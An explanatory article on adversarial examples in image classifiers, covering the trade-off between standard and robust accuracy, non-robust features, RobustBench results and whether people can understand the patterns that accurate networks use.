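# Accuracy, robustness and human understanding of neural networks

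## What is claimed about accuracy, robustness and understanding?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. Neural networks classify photographs very accurately, but they also make errors that look absurd to people. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. The change can be too small for people to notice. One explanation is that networks learn patterns that predict the right label well but that people cannot see. Some researchers conclude from this that a network that uses such patterns may never make intuitive sense to anyone.

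The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They raised or lowered the pixel values by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern of changes on its own looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

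Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why such small changes can have a large effect. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of *n* input values, an attacker can shift each value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then increases the sum, by ε × *m* × *n* in total, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so shifts of 0.007 increase the sum by roughly 1,050 times the average weight size. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. A whole network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

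### Standard accuracy and robust accuracy

A classifier takes an input *x*, here an image written as a list of numbers, and returns a label. During training, a loss function *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) scores how badly the network with parameters θ does on an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

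*D* is the distribution the examples come from, and 𝔼 means an average over it. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The formula does not cover inputs that are close to the examples but not among them, so a network can score well and still misclassify a near-copy of a picture it gets right.

Robustness is defined relative to a perturbation set Δ, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input. Usually Δ contains every change smaller than a fixed size ε under some measure of distance. If the measure is the largest change to any single value, as in the panda example, the attacker can alter the whole image, but only faintly. If it is Euclidean distance, the attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the worst change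 in Δ. It can never exceed standard accuracy, because Δ includes leaving the image unchanged.

People choose which changes go into Δ, and this choice first brings human perception into an otherwise purely statistical subject. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted Δ to capture which images look alike to a human viewer, and used small changes to pixel values as a workable stand-in. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, note that other researchers have used rotations and smooth distortions, and that the right choice depends on the domain. A network that is robust to the changes in Δ may therefore not be robust to any others.

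Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training objective. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a maximum nested inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The attack finds, for each example, the allowed change δ that makes the network's loss as large as possible. Training then chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses over the data small. In practice a computer alternates between the two steps, using the current network to attack a batch of images and then adjusting the parameters so that the network does better on the attacked images. From here on, a standard network is one trained for accuracy alone, and a robust network is one trained adversarially.

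Training on the worst changes to an image, rather than random ones, matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their quick one-step attack fooled a standard network on 89.4% of test images and an adversarially trained network on 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, and the attack still succeeded 86.2% or 90.4% of the time, depending on the noise.

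But researchers usually cannot compute the worst change exactly, so Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed set. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that such searches come close to the worst case, but not proof, so a stronger attack could still lower a published figure for robust accuracy. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

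### From brittle features to a limit on explanation

Why should ordinary training produce networks that break so easily? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, blame the data. They define a feature as any function *f* from the input to a number, so that a measure of how furry an animal looks would count, and so would some obscure combination of pixel values. Take a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and scale each feature so that its average is zero and its variance one. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

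$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if the agreement survives an attacker who picks the most damaging allowed change for every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

(The "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can force.) A non-robust feature is useful on natural data, but an allowed change can destroy or reverse its link to the label. The ordinary loss rewards usefulness but not robustness, so training will use any pattern that helps, with no preference for features such as ears and tails. Ilyas and colleagues supported this account with experiments in which networks learned to classify real photographs from training images that looked mislabelled to people.

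Their paper ends with a consequence for interpretability, the study of what networks compute and why. They write that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations of it that are "both human-meaningful and faithful", where faithful means matching what the network computes. Many tools for explaining image classifiers build in an assumption about what a sensible picture looks like, for instance that it should be smooth. Ilyas and colleagues object that this hides patterns the network uses. In their view, human assumptions must instead be built into the model itself during training.

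Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT working on interpretability and adversarial attacks, went further in a 2023 blog post. He judged the evidence for useful non-robust features overwhelming, at least for vision, and inferred a "fairly fundamental tradeoff" between performance and both robustness and interpretability. He suggested that people may never fully reach a "prosaic understanding" of a non-robust network, however hard they try. Ilyas and colleagues had limited their claim to models that rely on non-robust features. In Casper's view, avoiding those features to make a network understandable would also make it perform worse.

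### The argument and what would refute it

Neither source sets the reasoning out as a list. Put in order, it runs:

1. Accuracy and robustness conflict: beyond some point, a network can gain robust accuracy only by losing standard accuracy.
2. They conflict because natural data contain useful non-robust features and accurate networks use them.
3. People cannot intuitively grasp those features.
4. So no faithful explanation of an accurate network can be intuitive.

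The claims about features and about people would still apply to existing standard networks if accuracy and robustness did not conflict. The conflict matters because, without it, anyone who wanted an intelligible network could train a robust one that was just as accurate.

A single network could refute the claim that accuracy and robustness conflict for a given data set and perturbation set, if it matched the best standard networks on unaltered images and kept nearly all of that accuracy under the strongest attacks available. Such a network is conceivable, although Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which robust accuracy provably falls towards zero as standard accuracy approaches 100%. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial data set on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training on it still finds an accurate classifier that is not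 robust. Networks can therefore use non-robust features that they do not need, so their use of these features does not establish that robustness must reduce accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine whether natural images resemble the first construction or the second.

The account based on features would fail if adversarial changes usually carried no information about the label and only exploited flaws left by training. Some changes do fit that description. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples constructed by the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, from which a network cannot learn to classify real images, and they accept that adversarial vulnerability may have several causes. One possible alternative cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. But explaining some of the errors this way would not refute the conclusion about understanding, which requires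 only that accurate networks use non-robust features to a substantial degree. They could do that and also be fragile for other reasons.

The claim about human understanding has the least argument behind it. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and the claim rests almost entirely on the "thus". The reasoning seems to be that Δ contains only changes people do not notice, so people cannot see in the picture a feature that reverses under such a change. That is plausible, but people might still understand the feature by other means. For example, a feature could add up the brightness of every second pixel and subtract the brightness of the rest. Neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, so the two totals nearly cancel, and an attacker could swamp the difference by making one set of pixels faintly brighter and the other faintly darker.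 People would not notice the change, but they could still understand the feature, because one sentence describes it completely. The features inside real networks may be far messier, but that would have to be shown separately from their brittleness.

Experiments with people could settle much of this. If volunteers learned, with practice or a suitable display, to sort images by their non-robust features, or to predict how a network would respond to them, the claim would be in doubt. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes two large psychophysics experiments on feature visualisation, a popular technique that generates an image to which one unit of a network responds strongly. The images gave participants no more information than simple baselines did. This result counts against the technique but leaves open what people could learn from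 a better one.

Even if people cannot grasp the features, the conclusion depends on the further assumption that a faithful explanation must be built from those features one at a time. An explanation at another level would refute that assumption if it covered the non-robust features and people could apply it without calculation. The conclusion also depends on how many of a network's decisions the non-robust features determine. If they determined only a few, an explanation that ignored them would be slightly unfaithful but still right nearly all the time.

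### Intuitive understanding and full explanation

Casper claimed that a non-robust network probably cannot be fully explained through features that people grasp intuitively. He did not claim that a full explanation is impossible. Intuitive understanding means grasping what a network computes through concepts a person can recognise and use without calculation. An explanation can be faithful or intuitive without being both. A complete list of a network's parameters and operations is perfectly faithful but gives nobody any intuition. A clean picture of a dog's ear, offered as the reason for the label "dog", is easy to understand but may not reflect what the network computes.

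In a podcast interview with Casper, Filan (2023) asked how strongly non-robust features count against human intuition. A mathematical pattern can look random until someone proves a theorem that explains it, and each step of the proof may be easy to follow even though the pattern was not. Filan suggested that non-robust features might similarly look baffling but be explicable through facts that people find intuitive.

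Casper thought this made sense. He explained that by a human-centred approach he had meant one in which a person can look at something and easily describe it in words, which people can't do with typical adversarial changes to images. He said a looser kind of explanation would need "some sort of change in the primitives", meaning the basic items used in the explanation. Particular perturbations could serve as these primitives, even though each looks like glitter to a person. He expected such work to depend heavily on automation. He was also less pessimistic about the trade-off between robustness and accuracy than the phrase "fairly fundamental" suggests. He said adversarially trained networks usually do somewhat worse on clean images, but even if the trade-off is fundamental, it may not be very large, and a good choice of methods might shrink it.

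## Must a network give up accuracy to become robust?

Whether the trade-off can be removed depends on its cause. If it is inherent in natural images, no amount of data, computing power or ingenuity will remove it. But it could also come from too few training images, too small a network or a poor training method, in which case it should shrink as these improve, and robust networks could one day be as accurate as any others.

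### A task that forces the choice

Tsipras and colleagues invented a task in which the data alone force the choice. It has two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each input consists of one strong feature, *x*₁, and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

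The strong feature equals the label with probability *p*. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small value η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1.

Suppose that *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 100, to 0.01, and leaves the centre at 0.03. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its centre, so it gives the right label 99.87% of the time. Training for accuracy alone will therefore favour the weak features.

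An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.06 barely affects the strong feature, whose two possible values are 2 apart. But shifting every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. Its accuracy is 84% after a shift of 0.02 and 98% after a shift of 0.01.

A cleverer way of combining the features would not help. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can shift each value by at least 2η, then

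$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

The proof depends on attacked examples that look exactly like unattacked ones. Take an example of class +1 whose strong feature is right. The attacker subtracts 2η from each weak feature, which gives the weak features the distribution they have in class −1. The example now looks like an unattacked example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that outputs +1 for some share of such inputs gets that share of the attacked examples right and the same share of the unattacked ones wrong. The strong feature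 is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each percentage point of standard error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

That leaves attacked examples whose strong feature is wrong. They look like unattacked examples of the other class whose strong feature is right, which are 19 times as common. A classifier that gets the attacked examples right therefore loses far more standard accuracy than it gains in robust accuracy. The same reasoning applies with the classes swapped, and adding up the cases gives the theorem.

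More data would not help either, because the theorem applies even to a classifier that knows the whole distribution. With the numbers above, the best possible classifier weights each of the 10,001 features by how well it predicts the label and is right 99.95% of the time. The theorem limits its robust accuracy to about 1%.

Tsipras and colleagues also worked out how training affects a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, in such a task. They assumed that the weak features are slightly stronger (η at least 0.04 for *d* = 10,000) and that *p* is at most 0.975. Ordinary training then gives the classifier more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training brings both accuracies to *p* by making the classifier rely on the strong feature. The loss of standard accuracy in this task therefore does not come from a flaw in adversarial training.

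### Do natural images force it too?

The theorem depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If *p* = 1, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Whether natural images force a trade-off therefore depends largely on whether their robust features are enough to identify every image.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training, by restricting a standard one to the pixels most correlated with the label. As they allowed more pixels, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. This matches the invented task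 well, but a linear classifier can only add up weighted pixels and cannot recognise a shape, so a better classifier might still be both accurate and robust.

People recognise most photographs, and small changes to the pixels don't fool them, but this doesn't show that a network can be robust without losing accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision also gives up some accuracy for robustness. But human errors have other causes too. For example, the ImageNet benchmark requires telling apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, which is hard for anyone who hasn't learned the breeds.

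Ordinary training can also give up robustness without gaining any accuracy, as it does on the artificial data set of Ilyas and colleagues. The same thing happens in the task above if *p* = 1, so that the strong feature is always right. A simple way to train a linear classifier is to multiply each training example by its label and use the average as the weights. With plenty of data, the weights come out as 1 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. There are so many weak features that together they count nine times as much as the strong one. This classifier has 99.96% standard accuracy, but an attack of 0.06 per feature cuts its accuracy to 0.4%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would score 100% with or without the attack. The loss of robustness here comes from the training rule, and a better rule would avoid it entirely.

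Another approach is to measure how far apart the classes are. If every two images from different classes differ by more than 2ε, an attacker who can change each image by at most ε cannot make them identical, so some function labels every image correctly even after such changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances for several image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. They concluded that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle for these images.

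That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, two random examples almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of their 10,000 weak features, far more than twice the attack of 0.06. A finite sample from that task would therefore pass the same test, even though no classifier for the task is both very accurate and robust. A function could memorise the right label around every example in the sample, but it would not generalise to new examples. The distances rule out one simple kind of conflict, in which images of different classes are nearly identical, but they don't show whether anyone can learn a rule that is accurate and robust on new photographs.

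### Too little data or too small a network

Tsipras and colleagues mention the need for more training data as a separate drawback of robustness, and credit the finding to Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), who studied a task in which every feature is equally useful. Suppose that an input has 10,000 values, each centred at +1 or −1 depending on the class, with random noise of standard deviation 5. Multiplying a single training example by its label then gives the weights of a linear classifier that is more than 99.9% accurate.

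But those weights are mostly noise. Their average size is about 4, whereas noise-free weights would all have size 1. The noise adds nothing on average to the score for the right class, which is about 10,000, but it lets an attacker lower that score further. An attacker who can shift each value by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the total size of the weights, or about 20,000, which reverses nearly every answer. Averaging 100 training examples removes most of the noise, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,000, and both standard and robust accuracy are close to 100%.

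In Schmidt and colleagues' analysis, one example is enough for standard accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. Not all of the extra examples need labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Robust Alignment* that, for a task of this kind, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to that square root can close the gap between standard and robust error. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed that limited data can also cause adversarial training to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In their examples, this happens even though the best possible model is both accurate and robust, and adding unlabelled data removes the conflict between the two.

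A classifier can also be too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe a task from Preetum Nakkiran in which every linear classifier obeys

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \;\ge\; 1 \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%. Nakkiran attributed the trade-off to the simplicity of the classifiers, not to robustness itself, because a classifier that can draw a more complicated boundary between the classes may be both accurate and robust. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, however complex, so a larger network would not avoid the trade-off in their task, although Morris and colleagues describe that task as a limit on linear classifiers too.

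Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimated how many parameters a network might need to be robust. About *n* parameters are enough to fit *n* training examples. But they proved that, under certain conditions, a function needs roughly *n* × *d* parameters to fit noisy labels closely and still change smoothly between inputs, where *d* is the number of values in each input. This explains how a network can classify its training images perfectly and still be too small to be robust. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so *n* × *d* is about 150 million parameters. This is only a rough guide, because photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways and most CIFAR-10 labels are right. Having enough parameters also doesn't guarantee that a network will be robust.

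Morris and colleagues studied the case where neither the amount of data nor the complexity of the classifier is limited. For a task with two classes, they compared the classifier that makes the fewest possible errors on unaltered inputs with the one that makes the fewest possible errors under attack. They proved that the boundaries these classifiers draw through the space of inputs must lie close together. The distance between them is at most a constant times ε if the more accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if that boundary has corners. The robust classifier therefore approaches the most accurate one as the attacker's power, ε, shrinks.

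This is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues assume that the probability of each class varies continuously and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary. In the invented task, however, the strong feature jumps between two values. The constant also depends on the data and can grow in proportion to the number of input values. Even an attack of 0.06 is twice the distance from zero to the centre of a weak feature in the invented task. So the result is reassuring about very small changes but does not establish that 8/255 is small enough for photographs.

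The version for limited data is even further from practice. The number of examples sufficient for its guarantee grows as (1/ε) to the power *Cd*, with *C* between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits even when *C* is 1.5. Real networks may need far fewer examples, but only experiments can show how many.

### What robustness costs in practice

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. With few training images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. They think the attacked images then work as extra training data, teaching the network to ignore changes that don't matter. With more images the benefit disappeared, and on the full datasets the robust networks were less accurate than standard ones. This gap grew with ε.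 Adding unaltered images to each training batch raised standard accuracy a little but usually lowered robust accuracy roughly in proportion.

In these experiments, the loss of accuracy grew with the amount of data, as one would expect if the data forced the trade-off. With more examples, a standard network can make better use of weak features, but adversarial training prevents it from doing so. However, the experiments used no more images than the original collections contained. Researchers have since used image generators to make hundreds of millions of extra training images, and the results look quite different.

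*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and software package from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tracks these results under a common test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. The leaderboard generally admits only defences that use no randomness, run no optimisation while classifying and leave attackers a usable gradient. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to compute without making the network much more robust. Researchers can also submit attacks aimed at a particular network, and the leaderboard then lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

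MeanSparse, which edits a network after training to suppress small variations in its features, seemed to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 75.28%, but a tailored attack lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. The original network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and still led the leaderboard in April 2026. The top ten entries all date from 2023 and 2024. The lack of newer ones may mean that progress has slowed, or only that fewer people submit their networks.

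The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Except in the last row, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Each network's name gives its depth and width, so WideResNet-94-16 is deeper and wider than WideResNet-28-10.

| Network and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
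| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS, a standard and a robust network combined (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16, attacker limited by Euclidean distance 0.5 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |

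The network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored almost 30 percentage points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues on robust accuracy, and more than 6 points higher on standard accuracy. Both could not have improved together if the whole loss of accuracy that researchers measured in 2018 had been unavoidable given the nature of the data. Most of that loss must have come from too little training data, small networks or the training method.

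The remaining loss of accuracy depends on which networks are compared. The leading robust network is 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than the standard network in the table. But that standard network is smaller, and the leaderboard lists no synthetic images for it, so a standard network as large and trained with synthetic images would probably do better. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, roughly six points above the leading robust network. Two robust networks have the same design as the standard one, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer. The one in the table is 2.3 points less accurate than the standard network, and the other, with 63.89% robust accuracy, is 1.1 points less accurate.

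Network size clearly contributes to both standard and robust accuracy. One group trained three networks of different sizes on the same 100 million synthetic images. From the smallest network to the largest, standard accuracy rose from 87.35% to 87.50% to 88.74%, while robust accuracy rose much more, from 58.50% to 63.38% to 66.10%.

The quality of the data seems to matter more than the quantity. A WideResNet-28-10 trained in 2021 on 100 million synthetic images reached 87.50% standard accuracy. The one in the table used only 20 million images from a better generator and reached 92.44%, with higher robust accuracy. The training may also have differed in other ways, so better images may not explain the whole improvement.

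With fixed resources, researchers still have to trade some of one kind of accuracy for the other. MixedNUTS combines a standard network with a robust one trained with 50 million synthetic images. The table also includes a single network with the same design as the robust one, trained with as many synthetic images. MixedNUTS has 1.9 points more standard accuracy than that network, but 1.0 point less robust accuracy.

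The result also depends on the perturbation set. When the attacker is limited by Euclidean distance, the leading robust network scores 95.54% on unaltered images, more than the standard network in the table. Networks with mathematically proven robustness give up much more accuracy. One on the leaderboard has a guaranteed robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, but its standard accuracy is only 44.73%.

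Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top model on RobustBench reaches 75.22% standard accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the record for robust accuracy was still just under 60% in mid-2024.

Robust networks can also lose accuracy in ways that tests on clean photographs do not measure. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, and three robust networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but fog is an exception. Someone who wants a network for foggy roads would lose far more accuracy by choosing one that is robust to pixel changes than the leaderboard suggests.

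### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much more data and larger networks could achieve. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, from generators of different quality. They then fitted the results to a formula:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. *E′* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Both *E′* and *B′* depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. After converting loss to accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images.

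Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors about 3,000 years. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends almost a billion times beyond the largest experiment. A better training method or network design could change the curve long before then. The formula also describes a loss that combines performance on altered and unaltered images, and the published limit is for robust accuracy alone, so neither shows whether the gap in standard accuracy would close.

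Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. For example, people no longer called one picture of a horse a horse after the attack. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and changing every pixel by 8/255 can evidently alter what some of them seem to show.

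The close match between the two limits is suggestive, but one is a distant extrapolation and the other comes from a small group of people. The human result is more useful because it changes what counts as success. If the perturbation set contains changes that turn a horse into something else, a network that classifies images as people do should change its answer. On this estimate, a network with nearly 100% standard accuracy and 90% robust accuracy would already match people, and one that scored 100% on both would have to label some perturbed images differently from people.

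These altered images resemble the attacked examples in the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, which look like ordinary examples of another class. In their task, however, such ordinary examples really occur, and a classifier has to get them wrong to be robust. Real photographs that nearly match the altered horse but have a different correct label may be extremely rare. If so, a network could keep labeling the altered picture a horse without measurably losing accuracy on unaltered photographs, even though people would disagree. The human ceiling therefore limits robust accuracy for a network that classifies images as people do, but it does not show that robustness must reduce standard accuracy.

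### What better training recovers

If some of the drop in accuracy comes from the training method, a better method should raise both standard and robust accuracy with the same network and data. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report such gains, and two of them trace part of the drop to how adversarial training handles difficult images.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, studied images on which attacks still succeed after adversarial training. Researchers had generally assumed that networks had not learned these images well enough. Wang and Liu measured how much an attack changed the network's scores for the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Successful attacks changed the scores more than failed ones in a standard network, but less in an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had already learned to treat the attacked image much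 like the original, but the boundary between classes lay too close to the image.

They concluded that adversarial training pushes too hard on such images. Their remedy encourages the scores to change steadily between the original image and the attacked one, so that half of the change occurs by the halfway point. They report better combinations of standard and robust accuracy than four common methods and 12 more recent ones achieved.

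Wang, Ye and colleagues tested more directly whether the lost accuracy makes a network more robust. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training images that an attacker could make it misclassify with changes less than a tenth of the usual size. Weakening or removing the attacks on these images during training hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitably weakened attack improved standard accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images instead made the network much less robust. So for the images closest to the decision boundary, full-strength adversarial training reduces standard accuracy and adds almost no robustness. The final method, which also adds a term to the loss, achieved a better trade-off than four common methods and 14 recent ones.

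A third approach changes fewer of the network's parameters. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-10. In one such network, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the training signal from attacked images. Setting those parameters to zero after adversarial training reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%.

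They therefore trained only the parameters with the strongest signal. On the same network, this gave 3.04 points more standard accuracy and 2.83 points more robust accuracy than LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the network instead of its original parameters. It also gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network under all four attacks they tried. The selected parameters may not be specific to robustness, because setting them to zero also cut standard accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

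All three papers mostly compare methods on networks that are much less robust than the leaders on RobustBench, so the gains may be smaller for the best networks. None of the methods makes a robust network as accurate as the best standard ones. But a method that improves both standard and robust accuracy on the same network and data shows that the older method left both lower than they had to be. The six-point gap to the best standard networks on CIFAR-10 therefore probably overstates how much accuracy a network must give up to be robust on these images. The whole gap could even be due to data, network size and training, since nobody has shown that natural photographs lack robust features good enough to identify them.

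## Do networks rely on patterns that people cannot see?

Existing networks may use non-robust features even if robust ones are enough to identify every photograph. To look for direct evidence of this, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but not the training method. They built image collections in which only certain features could help a network learn the right labels, trained standard networks on them, and tested those networks on unaltered photographs.

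### Fragile by whose measure?

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if it predicts the label on natural images but an allowed change to the image can destroy or reverse its link to the label. A two-class classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. In a deep network, the features are the activations in the last layer before the output.

Robustness depends on how an attacker's changes are measured as much as on the data. Suppose one feature is centred at +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another is centred at +0.05 or −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Each gives the right label 97.7% of the time, because each centre is two standard deviations from zero. An attacker who can shift any value by 0.1 lowers the accuracy of the large feature to 96.4% and that of the small one to 2.3%. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered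 data, which is the same for both features.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for data that follow bell curves. Classifiers of such data are vulnerable because the distance measure that separates the classes differs from the one that limits the attacker. Adversarial training makes the classifier treat every feature as noisier than it is, so it gives less weight to the small features.

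Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every data set has non-robust features in this sense. For any robust feature, one can define a twin that has the same value on every natural image but the opposite value on slightly altered ones. The twin is useful and non-robust, yet it reveals nothing about the images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits some unwanted cases, such as a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one, and they rely on their experiments to exclude these cases. They need to show that photographs contain fragile patterns that a network can learn from some images and use on others.

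### Images rebuilt from a network's own features

Their first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took a robust network and treated its last-layer activations, *g*(*x*), as a list of the features it uses. For each training image *x*, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps, until the robust network responded to it almost as it did to *x*:

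$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

They gave the adjusted image *x*ᵣ the label of *x*. Features that the robust network ignores should keep roughly the values they had in the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label. In the resulting "robustified" training set, the features that predict the label are mainly those the robust network uses.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network instead of the robust one. The control images still look more like the random starting images than like *x*, so many of their labels look wrong to a person. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on each collection and tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with an attacker limited by Euclidean distance.

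| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
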